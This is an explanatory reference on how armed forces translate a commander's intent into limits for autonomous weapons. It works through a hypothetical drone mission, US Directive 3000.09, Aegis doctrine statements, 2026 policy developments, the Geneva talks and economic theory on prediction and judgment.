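# Human roles in operating and supporting autonomous weapons under commander's intent

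## Commander's intent, autonomous weapons and the people around them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It depends on people to make it serve its commander's intent. They set its limits, launch it, monitor it, repair it, update its software and answer for the results. Armed forces have long directed human subordinates by telling them the purpose of an operation and leaving much of the rest to their judgment. A weapon lacks that judgment, so people have to supply it, mostly in advance.

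### One mission from order to review

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river between four and six in the morning. Enemy reserves wait in a town to the north, and one road runs from there to the crossing. The brigade commander orders armed drones to stop vehicles on that road for those two hours. She expects jamming to disrupt the radio links, so the drones must find and attack targets by themselves.

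It takes many people to carry out an order that the commander gives in a few seconds. An intelligence analyst works out what normally uses the road before dawn and finds army lorries, a milk tanker and the ambulance from a district clinic. A legal adviser checks the plan against the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. A mission planner enters the road as a strip on a digital map and the two hours as a start and a stop time. The planner also turns the word "vehicles" into a target profile, the stored description, such as a shape or heat signature, that a weapon compares with its sensor data to pick targets. The commander's meaning can easily be lost at this step. She surely did not mean the ambulance, but she may or may not have meant a lorry driving away from the river, so the planner has to ask her or guess.

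Meanwhile a communications specialist plans the radio links and decides what the drones should do when a link fails. Maintainers charge the batteries, align the cameras and fit the munitions, and a data specialist loads the latest target profiles. Months earlier, engineers wrote the software that recognises vehicles and testers checked it, though they may never have tried it on vehicles caked in mud.

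The operator is the person who launches, directs or supervises the weapon during a mission. She checks the settings and launches the drones at ten to four. By ten past five the last troops are across, fifty minutes early. Soldiers posted beside the road would hear of this, or work it out, and would at least ask whether to keep firing. The drones keep attacking until six unless the operator recalls them. To do that, she needs a working link and a colleague at headquarters who remembers to pass on the news. A ground crew then meets the returning drones, some still carrying live munitions, and makes them safe. Analysts review the recordings, and at the after-action review the commander compares what the drones hit with what she wanted them to hit. If they hit the milk tanker, somebody has to trace the error to the profile, the camera, the map or the order itself, and correct it before the next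 flight.

### Intent, command and control

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state, which guides subordinates when no further orders come. At the river, the purpose is to keep enemy reserves away from the crossing. The method, which is the only part the commander said aloud, is to attack military vehicles on the road from the air for two hours. The end state might be a brigade on the far bank, with the road still usable and its civilian traffic unharmed.

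Commander's intent is part of mission command, in which leaders state their intent and set limits, and subordinates decide how to carry out the intent within them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a study of soldiers working with robots, traces the practice some 150 years to the Prussian Army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Some German units used it in both world wars. It is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command, and the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces all profess to follow it. Mission command involves four jobs: establishing intent, settling roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. The constraints include rules of engagement, which can conflict with the intent. If they forbid firing near the clinic, the drones may not attack there, even if attacking would help the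 crossing.

Command is also distinct from control. In the Australian Defence Force doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to decide and lead. Control is authority over only part of what a subordinate organisation does, and is concerned with carrying out orders. Deciding that the road must be closed is command, while rerouting a drone around a storm is control. Machines have taken over much of control in this sense, but nobody has proposed a way for them to hold accountability.

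Commander's intent works between people because most of it can go unsaid. The Australian doctrine gives commanders a duty to make sure everyone understands the problem, gives subordinates a duty to use initiative within the intent, and relies on mutual trust. A lieutenant sent to block the road has taken the same courses as her commander and has seen ambulances before. If the radio fails, she can work out what the commander would say, so her orders don't have to cover every case. The drones have only the strip of map, the two times and the profile, with nothing to guide them in situations the planner failed to foresee.

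Whether machines could ever take a full part in mission command is debatable. Hepworth and colleagues compared its principles with what machines can do, and for several principles they answered "yes and no", depending on context. They still argue that as machines become more autonomous, the human role moves from control towards command. They therefore consider "meaningful human control", a popular phrase for the human involvement that responsible use of such machines requires, too close to micro-management. Their argument rests on definitions and an imagined operation, so it clarifies the idea but is not evidence that a machine can follow an intent. People also fall short of the ideal, since lieutenants can misread orders, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that Western armies differ considerably in how far they practise the mission command they profess.

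### Which weapons are autonomous

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines one as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The original 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the missing word. The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it may seem. The wording may change again, because a presidential memo of June 2026 ordered an updated directive, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command".

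The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. In its account, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when information from its sensors matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose the particular target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The Red Cross emphasises this lack of knowledge, while the American definition focuses on what the operator no longer needs to do. The Red Cross's emphasis is more uncomfortable for the brigade commander, who has authorised attacks on vehicles that nobody has yet seen.

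The American and Red Cross definitions do not require a weapon to understand anything. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence set a much stricter standard, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction. The river drones would not meet that standard, and perhaps no weapon would, but the drones do meet the American and Red Cross definitions. Intent is a problem because a weapon can count as autonomous under these definitions without understanding what its commander is trying to achieve.

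A remotely piloted aircraft is not an autonomous weapon, because people at a distance fly it and decide when it fires. The Council on Foreign Relations also excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs and those loitering munitions that circle until a good moment to strike a target a person has already picked. The directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous. They may track, prioritise and home in on targets, provided that an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A general class such as "vehicles on this road" is not a specific target group, so the river drones are autonomous. The same drones would have been semi-autonomous if a scout had found one column of lorries and an operator had sent them after it.

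That boundary can become unclear while the weapons are in flight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade sending a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan doubts whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether anyone could hold the commander responsible for an unlawful attack if it did. The directive does not settle this because its rule concerns what the operator selected at launch, and the tanks scattered afterwards.

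A separate category of AI only recommends targets. It sifts images and reports and presents candidates to a person, who decides whether to attack. But the software may well shape what that person believes, and the person may accept its suggestions without adequate checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify these arrangements by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops attacks once the weapon is active. The directive's semi-autonomous weapons keep the operator in the loop, at least for choosing targets. Its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons put the operator on the loop, since they must be designed to let the operator end an attack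 before it causes unacceptable damage. The river drones start the morning with the operator on the loop, but the operator may be out of the loop once the jamming starts.

American policy asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not demand a human in the loop. The directive leaves the quoted phrase undefined, which Tan describes as deliberate; American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting. Public statements have been less careful. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, described a revision of American targeting doctrine that anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the same report, a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical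 operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official the present, but the doctrine moves away from the human control that the official emphasised.

An article in War on the Rocks argues for dropping the loop image because it suggests continuous human oversight in combat, which even conventional weapons do not have, and because the judgment that counts is the decision to authorise force before launch. The point is fair, since nobody supervises an artillery shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while the river drones stay up for two hours, long enough for the crossing to finish and the reason for the attacks to disappear. For weapons that linger, it matters a great deal whether someone can still intervene, and the loop terms at least distinguish the weapons that allow this from those that do not.

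### Who does what

The operator is the most visible of the people around the weapon, but many others can also defeat the commander's intent. The table lists their roles in the order they arise during the weapon's life, with a typical holder for each. Armed forces divide the work differently, and in a small unit one person may hold several roles.

| Stage | Task | Typical holder | If done badly |
|---|---|---|---|
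| Design and testing | Write the targeting software, decide which limits users can set, test under realistic conditions | Manufacturers' engineers, military programme offices, independent testers, weapons lawyers | The weapon takes a tractor for an armoured vehicle in conditions that nobody tried |
| Mission planning | Turn intent and rules of engagement into an area, times and a target profile | Commander's staff: planner, intelligence analyst, legal adviser, communications specialist | The settings permit attacks that the commander would have refused, or block those she wanted |
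| Launch | Check the settings, arm the weapon, confirm that the situation still fits the plan | Operator and ground crew | A sound weapon flies with yesterday's map |
| Supervision | Watch the weapon and the wider situation, and stop attacks when either goes wrong | Operator, with an officer at headquarters | The purpose lapses and the attacks continue |
| Recovery and repair | Make munitions safe, inspect, mend and recalibrate | Maintainers, munitions specialists, contractors | A misaligned sensor shifts the road fifty metres east |
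| Data and software updates | Correct faults, add new target profiles, retest | Developers, data specialists, intelligence analysts | An update cures one error and brings in another |
| Review | Compare results with intent, find causes, pass on corrections | Commander, analysts, investigators, lawyers | The unit blames the wrong cause and repeats the mistake |

The Department of Defense directive divides such duties among several offices. The military departments must certify that operators have the right training, combatant commanders must fit the weapons into mission planning, and test officials must set standards for the data that programmes collect after a weapon enters service. The directive mentions upkeep mainly as "logistics support" in a list, and says little about the people who do it, such as the sergeant who replaces a camera. Yet it lists human error, coding mistakes, degraded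 communications, jamming and decoys among the possible causes of failure, and the people in the lower half of the table can affect many of these.

Other recent American guidance gives these people more prominence. Military software rules that took effect in September 2026 keep developers fully accountable for code that AI tools generate or modify, and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Under a memo from the same month on defences against drones, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, delivering a system counts as a success only once operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires the right personnel, permissions and training. Both documents are instructions, not records of what units have done.

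### Three questions

The mission and the table raise three questions, which the rest of this reference takes up.

1. Does autonomy reduce human work, or move it elsewhere?
2. Can people keep the weapon to the commander's intent?
3. Who answers when the weapon departs from it?

The river drones need no pilot, but they do need a profile, a data specialist and someone to review the recordings. Whether they produce a net saving depends on figures that can't be derived from a definition. The Pentagon evidently expects a workforce of some size. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, and that an internal memo set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields for robotics.

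The Department of Defense directive partly answers the second question. It defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This covers an attack on the milk tanker but not a failure to attack a passing column of enemy lorries, which would wreck the commander's plan just as thoroughly. A weapon set cautiously enough to avoid unintended attacks will also miss more of the targets the commander wanted attacked.

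The third question concerns both law and fairness. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a weapon causes wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. The table also suggests the opposite worry, that a dozen people each contributed a little to the harm.

No single kind of evidence will answer all three questions. Doctrine sets out what armed forces demand of their people, but not what those people can manage in practice, especially when tired. Staffing records count real workers, but the long-running records concern remotely piloted aircraft, whose crews decide on every shot. Experiments let researchers vary one thing at a time and see whether supervisors miss more errors, but the participants are usually volunteers who are not under fire. Battlefield reports describe how people improvise in real danger, but they are limited by secrecy and influenced by their sources' interests.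 Accident investigators can reconstruct a failure minute by minute, but they rarely examine successful missions. Deciding who deserves blame also requires legal and moral argument, applied to facts that the other kinds of evidence provide.

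## Doctrine and design documents: how intent becomes machine limits

Armed forces write down how to convey a commander's intent to a weapon. They do this in policy, in doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight) and in rules that crews store in the weapon's computers. In each case, the difficulty is turning the commander's purpose into numbers the weapon can use.

### From one order to six settings

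The brigade commander's staff must turn her order into at least six settings before the river drones can fly. The table shows what they might enter and who might approve each entry, though armies divide this authority differently.

| Setting | Entry for the river mission | Who prepares it | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Army lorries and armoured vehicles, with a minimum match score | Intelligence analyst, data specialist | Commander, on legal advice |
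| Area | A strip along the road, minus the stretch beside the clinic | Mission planner | Operations officer, on legal advice |
| Time window | 04:00 to 06:00 | Mission planner | Operations officer |
| Permitted effects | One small warhead per vehicle, none near the culvert | Planner, munitions specialist | Commander, within limits from higher headquarters |
| Conditions for aborting | Match score drops, position uncertain, operator recalls | Planner, operator | Operations officer |
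| Lost radio link | Attack for 20 more minutes, then hold fire and return | Communications specialist | Commander |

Recognition software scores how closely each vehicle matches the target profile, and somebody has to make the moral choice of what score is high enough to attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty army lorries and ten civilian vehicles use the road. At a strict threshold, the software might accept 60% of the lorries and 1% of the civilian vehicles, so the drones would attack thirty lorries and probably no civilian vehicles. At a looser threshold, it might accept 90% and 10%, so they would attack forty-five lorries and, on average, one civilian vehicle. Real recognition software involves the same trade-off. A commander with a lawyer beside her should decide whether attacking fifteen more lorries justifies hitting a civilian vehicle, but the staff may see the choice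 only as a decimal on a data specialist's screen.

The planner has to allow for navigation error when drawing the area along the road. If jamming of satellite navigation can cause a drone to misjudge its position by a hundred metres, a clinic eighty metres from the road is in danger, and the planner has to exclude that stretch. For the time window, the planner must decide whether six o'clock is the last moment to begin an attack or to finish one.

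The permitted effects are based on the end state in the commander's intent. She wants to use the road afterwards, so the planner allows only small warheads and forbids attacks near the culvert, where a crater would cut the route. Abort conditions cover attacks that start well and then go wrong, for example because the match score falls as the drone gets closer and its camera captures more detail. The planner must also choose where a drone goes if it breaks off a dive with a live warhead.

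The lost-link setting is the hardest to choose, because the commander expects jamming. If the drones fly home whenever the link fails, the enemy can reopen the road with a jammer. If they keep attacking, nobody can recall them if the crossing finishes early. The twenty-minute limit is a compromise. If the link fails at 5:00, the attacks stop at 5:20, ten minutes after the last troops cross, instead of at 6:00. But if it fails at 4:10, the attacks stop at 4:30, and the enemy reserves have a clear road while much of the brigade is still waiting to cross. The commander should choose between those risks, but if a communications specialist picks the factory default, the specialist makes that choice instead.

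Each setting stands in for a reason. Since nobody can foresee every circumstance, some settings will stay in force after their reasons have gone.

### Doctrine statements in the Aegis system

Warships have carried stored orders of this kind for four decades. The US Navy's Aegis system, in service since 1983, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles to defend it against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one by one. Crews direct it partly through "doctrine statements", if-then rules entered in advance. Each rule describes a radar track by features such as speed, height, distance, heading and whether the aircraft answers the electronic signal that friendly aircraft recognise, and specifies what to do with a track that matches, such as label it or attack it.

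A captain who fears low-flying missiles from the east might approve a rule to engage any track that approaches from the east, below a hundred feet and above five hundred knots, and gives no friendly reply. She has then given the order to fire hours or days before any missile appears. Her staff can see from the rule exactly what she has authorised, and can test it against recorded or simulated tracks before activating it.

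Crews can also choose how much of the order to leave to the machine. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09 in 2012, describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018). In the manual mode, people direct the engagement most closely. Two intermediate modes automate more of the preparation but still require a person to decide to fire. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the system fires on its own at any track that fits an active statement, unless someone stops it. A crew can reserve Auto-Special for the fastest missiles and handle everything else in slower modes.

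Aegis's task is easier than the river drones'. Few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile, the need to save the ship does not lapse mid-mission, and the crew is close enough to switch the system off. Even so, a statement that is safe in mid-ocean can be deadly near a civil air route, so crews have to revise their statements as the ship moves and the threat changes. The US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries, which can also fire under stored rules, shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

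### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy extends this approach to every weapon that selects its own targets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires these weapons to complete their attacks within a period, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing.

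The directive calls for testing, training and doctrine that give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way against an enemy who adapts, which is less than a guarantee. A drone can stop when it departs from the commander's intentions only if someone has converted those intentions into limits it can detect, such as the edges of its strip or a time limit. After the early crossing, the river drones are still within their area and their hours, so nothing prompts them to stop or to call the operator, and jamming could block the call anyway.

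The directive's other requirements are meant to catch such problems earlier. Designers must make the controls readily understandable to trained operators. The display has to show the weapon's status and which actions are the operator's and which the weapon will perform. Designers must also provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military departments must certify operators and periodically review training and doctrine so that commanders, too, understand what the weapon's autonomy can do under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Testers have to examine any change made after a weapon's first operational trials, and the departments must watch for changes in the software or the surroundings that call for fresh tests. For the river drones, a new camera or snow covering the lorries might call for such tests.

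Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decide whether formal development may start. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials decide again. They must review an approved weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. A data specialist who loads a new class of target into the drones may therefore take them outside that approval, and commanders must then return to the officials before using the drones that way.

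Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they strike objects rather than people. This defensive exemption fits the normal use of Aegis but not the river drones, which search a road for targets and defend nothing nearby.

These officials judge a type of weapon rather than a particular mission, perhaps years before the commander at the river has heard of the weapon. When they approved the drones for roads in general, they could not have known about the clinic. The commander and her staff are responsible for the sign-offs in the table above. The directive requires commanders to use weapons with "appropriate care" and consistently with their design, testing and training.

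### Revisions, unpublished doctrine and bills in Congress

The 2023 edition was a modest revision. Breaking Defense, a trade news outlet, reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for programme officials and a working group to guide them, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

A bigger change may follow from the memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell on 3 September. On 24 July, Tan was still arguing over what the update should contain, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since. It may have finished one without announcing it, but the 2023 edition remains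 the one outsiders can examine.

The memorandum also addresses who may build limits into a weapon by directing agencies to write contracts that prevent companies from blocking the use of an AI system, disabling it or materially changing it. The Associated Press described a related dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Both sides have a good argument. A commander needs to know that a supplier will not switch off her equipment during a battle, but the supplier may know better than she does where its software fails.

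It is also unclear what the update will count as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. If a program at brigade headquarters chose the lorries and passed them to the drones as targets, testers and senior officials would then have to examine that program too. The proposal would bring more support staff under the directive and extend review to the stage where errors in translating the commander's intent tend to arise. Unless the definition is drafted carefully, it could also subject ordinary mapping and intelligence software to a slow approval process.

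In April 2026, the Pentagon approved, without public disclosure, a revised targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The public can still read only the 2018 edition. Bloomberg's reporters saw the new text, and according to their account, carried by NDTV, a chapter on the future describes AI initiating actions under human monitoring. The doctrine also says that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. The new edition also adds material on reducing civilian harm.

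A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Aegis does both in its Auto-Special mode, so the claim can be true only if a system of if-then rules does not count as AI.

Some senators want to put firmer rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The framework would partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive leaves undefined. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safes for manual control and send their controllers adequate monitoring data. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target,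 which would help analysts trace a strike on the milk tanker to its cause. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft's requirements would be hard to meet under jamming, because a drone that has lost its link cannot take instructions or send monitoring data. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Rival bills go further in places. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons, whereas the committee's draft would ban it only from decisions to launch or detonate them.

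The committee's framework is not law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that by mid-November the House had passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed in July, and staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text behind the framework, is in line to chair the committee afterwards, so the idea may well return. Support in the defence bill for the new Autonomous Warfare Command also looked weak in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

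### Pre-flight checks for an aircraft without a pilot

In 2020, E-International Relations, an online publication on world politics, published six guiding principles for autonomous weapons, separate from the eleven that states adopted at UN talks in 2019. The six principles cover how people should develop and use such weapons, not whether the weapons are acceptable. According to the principles, people cannot hand their legal duties to a machine, so designers must build weapons that people can operate in accordance with the commander's intent.

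They also recommend that as the risk to civilians rises, a more senior officer should authorise the weapon's use, and do so closer to the time of the attack. The weapon should operate autonomously only for as long as people can reasonably foresee the effects. By these standards, two hours over open sea might need only a captain's approval, while two hours over a road with a clinic beside it might call for a more senior officer, a shorter window, or both.

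An appendix compares the pre-flight checks and authorisations for a crewed bomber, a remotely piloted aircraft and a future autonomous version of that aircraft. Several countries already use the same control procedures for crewed bombers and remotely piloted aircraft. The drafters say the exact requirements for the autonomous version are not yet known, but they expect the essential checks to stay the same, with small modifications.

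The history supports them only up to a point. When air forces moved from bombers to remotely piloted aircraft, they took the crew out of the cockpit but kept people who looked at the target and decided whether to fire. An autonomous version removes that human check. The checklist could keep the same headings and still matter much more, because there would no longer be a person observing the target who might notice a mistake in the target data at take-off.

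### Authorising a weapon in advance

If the last human judgment comes before launch, people need a way to make it well. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive used in hospitals, which records what treatment a patient wants if she later becomes unable to decide. The control directive would record what a commander authorises a weapon to do when human decisions in real time are impractical. Events may move too fast, as in missile defence, or so slowly that attention wanders, as on a long undersea patrol, or one person may have too many machines to follow.

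The directive would come after a long period of what Devitt calls advance control planning. Commanders and specialists would work with the weapon in development, simulation, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. In simulation, they would slow down a fast weapon to examine each decision and speed up a slow one to follow a long patrol in one sitting. For a swarm, they would run many simulated missions and study how the results varied. The directive would work as an explicit contract that lawyers could compare with events after an incident.

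If the river brigade had followed this method, the commander might have watched simulated drones attack the road for fifty minutes after her troops had crossed, and she would probably have asked for a limit immediately. The method's main advantage is that people notice a missing instruction more easily when they see its consequences than when they read a list of settings.

The medical comparison has limits. A doctor uses her own judgment where the wording of a care directive does not fit the case, but the drones would apply theirs literally. The commander also signs for what happens to other people, not just to himself as a patient does. Devitt describes a way to build such a contract and leaves its legal and ethical terms to be settled for each weapon. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for the contract to mean much.

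### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues use Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" but base it on mission command. They propose that a commander delegate authority to a machine through her intent, and that the machine act on its own within that intent and a set of controls. Using ratings from an earlier assessment by Bunker, they judge that machines can meet the mission command principles of competence and risk acceptance but not mutual trust. They answer "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative.

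A commander can trust a machine that has proved reliable, but the machine cannot trust her in return. Her intent can set bounds on what the machine may do, but the confusion of battle makes those bounds hard to apply. Orders for simple tasks translate well to machines, but a broad mission includes many implied tasks that nobody has written down. Letting a machine take initiative becomes riskier as its surroundings grow more complex, because it is more likely to misread them and exceed its bounds.

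Hepworth and colleagues' "yes" for risk acceptance is too generous. They base it on a machine's ability to quantify risk and choose a course of action. A drone may calculate a 2% chance that a lorry is an ambulance, but accepting that risk means deciding that the attack is worth it and taking responsibility for the result. The commander does both when she approves the match score.

Their case against meaningful human control is mainly practical. Continuous supervision needs a radio link that the enemy will attack, and it defeats the purpose of buying autonomous weapons by slowing machines whose chief advantage is speed. However, much of the case depends on what "control" means. Drawing on earlier scholars, they list four elements common to definitions of meaningful human control: operators with adequate training and information, a means of intervening in time, thorough testing for predictable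 behaviour, and accountability throughout the weapon's life. They then define the concept more narrowly, as direct oversight by an operator who can step in. Every element except intervention would be just as necessary under meaningful human command, so the real disagreement is over intervention, particularly whether a weapon may keep attacking when nobody can reach it.

### Effectuating intentions or keeping control

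Governments have argued over this point for years. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that human control over a weapon is not an end in itself. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a screen recommends has complete control over the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. A missile that steers itself to its target gives the person who fired it less control, but is more likely to hit what that person intended. A rule requiring a permanent link to the operator would also let an enemy easily disable the weapon by breaking that link. Investigators can check whether a weapon met the American standard, at least in part, by comparing what it hit with what the commander ordered.

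The Red Cross replies that the user of an autonomous weapon may have no specific intention for it to carry out. The brigade commander intends to stop military vehicles in general, but she has not decided whether to attack the third lorry at 5:20. The law of war, however, requires people to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, all of which depend on the facts at the time. The Red Cross therefore wants people to keep enough control to apply the law to circumstances they can foresee.

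*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, explains how people could do this without approving every shot. It describes limits on the weapon, such as what it can target, where and for how long; measures to control the surroundings, such as keeping civilians away; and supervision that lets a person step in. The right combination depends on the context. A weapon used from a ship in mid-ocean can rely on limits and an empty sea, but one used near a road with morning traffic needs more supervision or a shorter mission. This approach answers the American point about reflexive button-pressing because it does not treat a person at a button as sufficient control.

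Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN human rights office is also concerned that unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals may increasingly get hold of them.

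The United States and the Red Cross would both have the river brigade limit the drones by target, place and time, test them, and train the operator. They differ over what happens when the jamming starts. Under American policy, the drones may continue if testing and the settings give sufficient confidence. The Red Cross would restrict such weapons to situations without civilians and keep a person able to deactivate them in time, so the milk tanker and the jammer would both count against this mission. The American case is strong where the surroundings are simple and the purpose is stable, as with a ship under missile attack, but weaker at the river, where the commander's intention can change while the settings stay the same.

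### The UN talks in Geneva

Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has dropped "meaningful human control" in favour of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the American preference for judgement with the Red Cross's insistence on control, so both sides can use it, but states still have to argue about what a given context requires.

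The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should bind states. The conference ended early on 21 November without settling that question and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

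About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal treaty negotiations. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a General Assembly committee resolution the month before.

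After more than ten years of discussion, the convention's members have agreed to draft a text, but the states whose weapons matter most have kept the right to decide later whether it will bind them. Until then, the general law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and national policy sets the detailed limits.

### Requirements and practice

These documents set out requirements and proposals, so they can't show what units do, such as whether anyone changed the lost-link setting from the factory default.

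There is a little evidence on how closely American developers follow the guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects for an October 2026 report, which KJZZ described in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most projects had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. But officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

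The auditors sampled only ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the questions covered development rather than use in the field. The principles also come from a memo, which lacks the force of a directive. Still, someone has to do continuous monitoring every week for as long as a weapon is in service, and three of the ten teams could not say whether anyone would.

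## Theory: why automation may create human work

A weapon that picks its own targets needs someone to keep checking that its software works, a job that did not exist when soldiers picked the targets. Some theorists expect automation to keep creating such jobs. Others point to the many jobs automation has eliminated and see no reason for armed forces to be an exception. The two groups disagree mainly about what happens to the human part of a decision when a machine takes over the rest.

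### Prediction gets cheaper, judgment more valuable

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist, argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that AI will make people more important in war. They later developed the argument in a journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

They first divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. For the river drones, the data are camera images of the road. Prediction, in the statistical sense, means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is an army lorry. Judgment determines what matters and how much, such as what stopping the lorry is worth and how bad it would be to hit an ambulance instead. The action is the attack. The military's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) describes the same cycle.

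The second premise is that recent AI is a prediction technology. Image recognition, translation, route planning and champion-level Go all consist of inferring something unknown from data, and machine learning has made such inference faster and cheaper.

The third premise, from economics, is that when a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. A fall in the price of bread, for example, expands the market for butter. Data and judgment complement prediction in the same way. A brigade that can identify a thousand vehicles an hour instead of ten has far more decisions to make about which of them it wants to attack.

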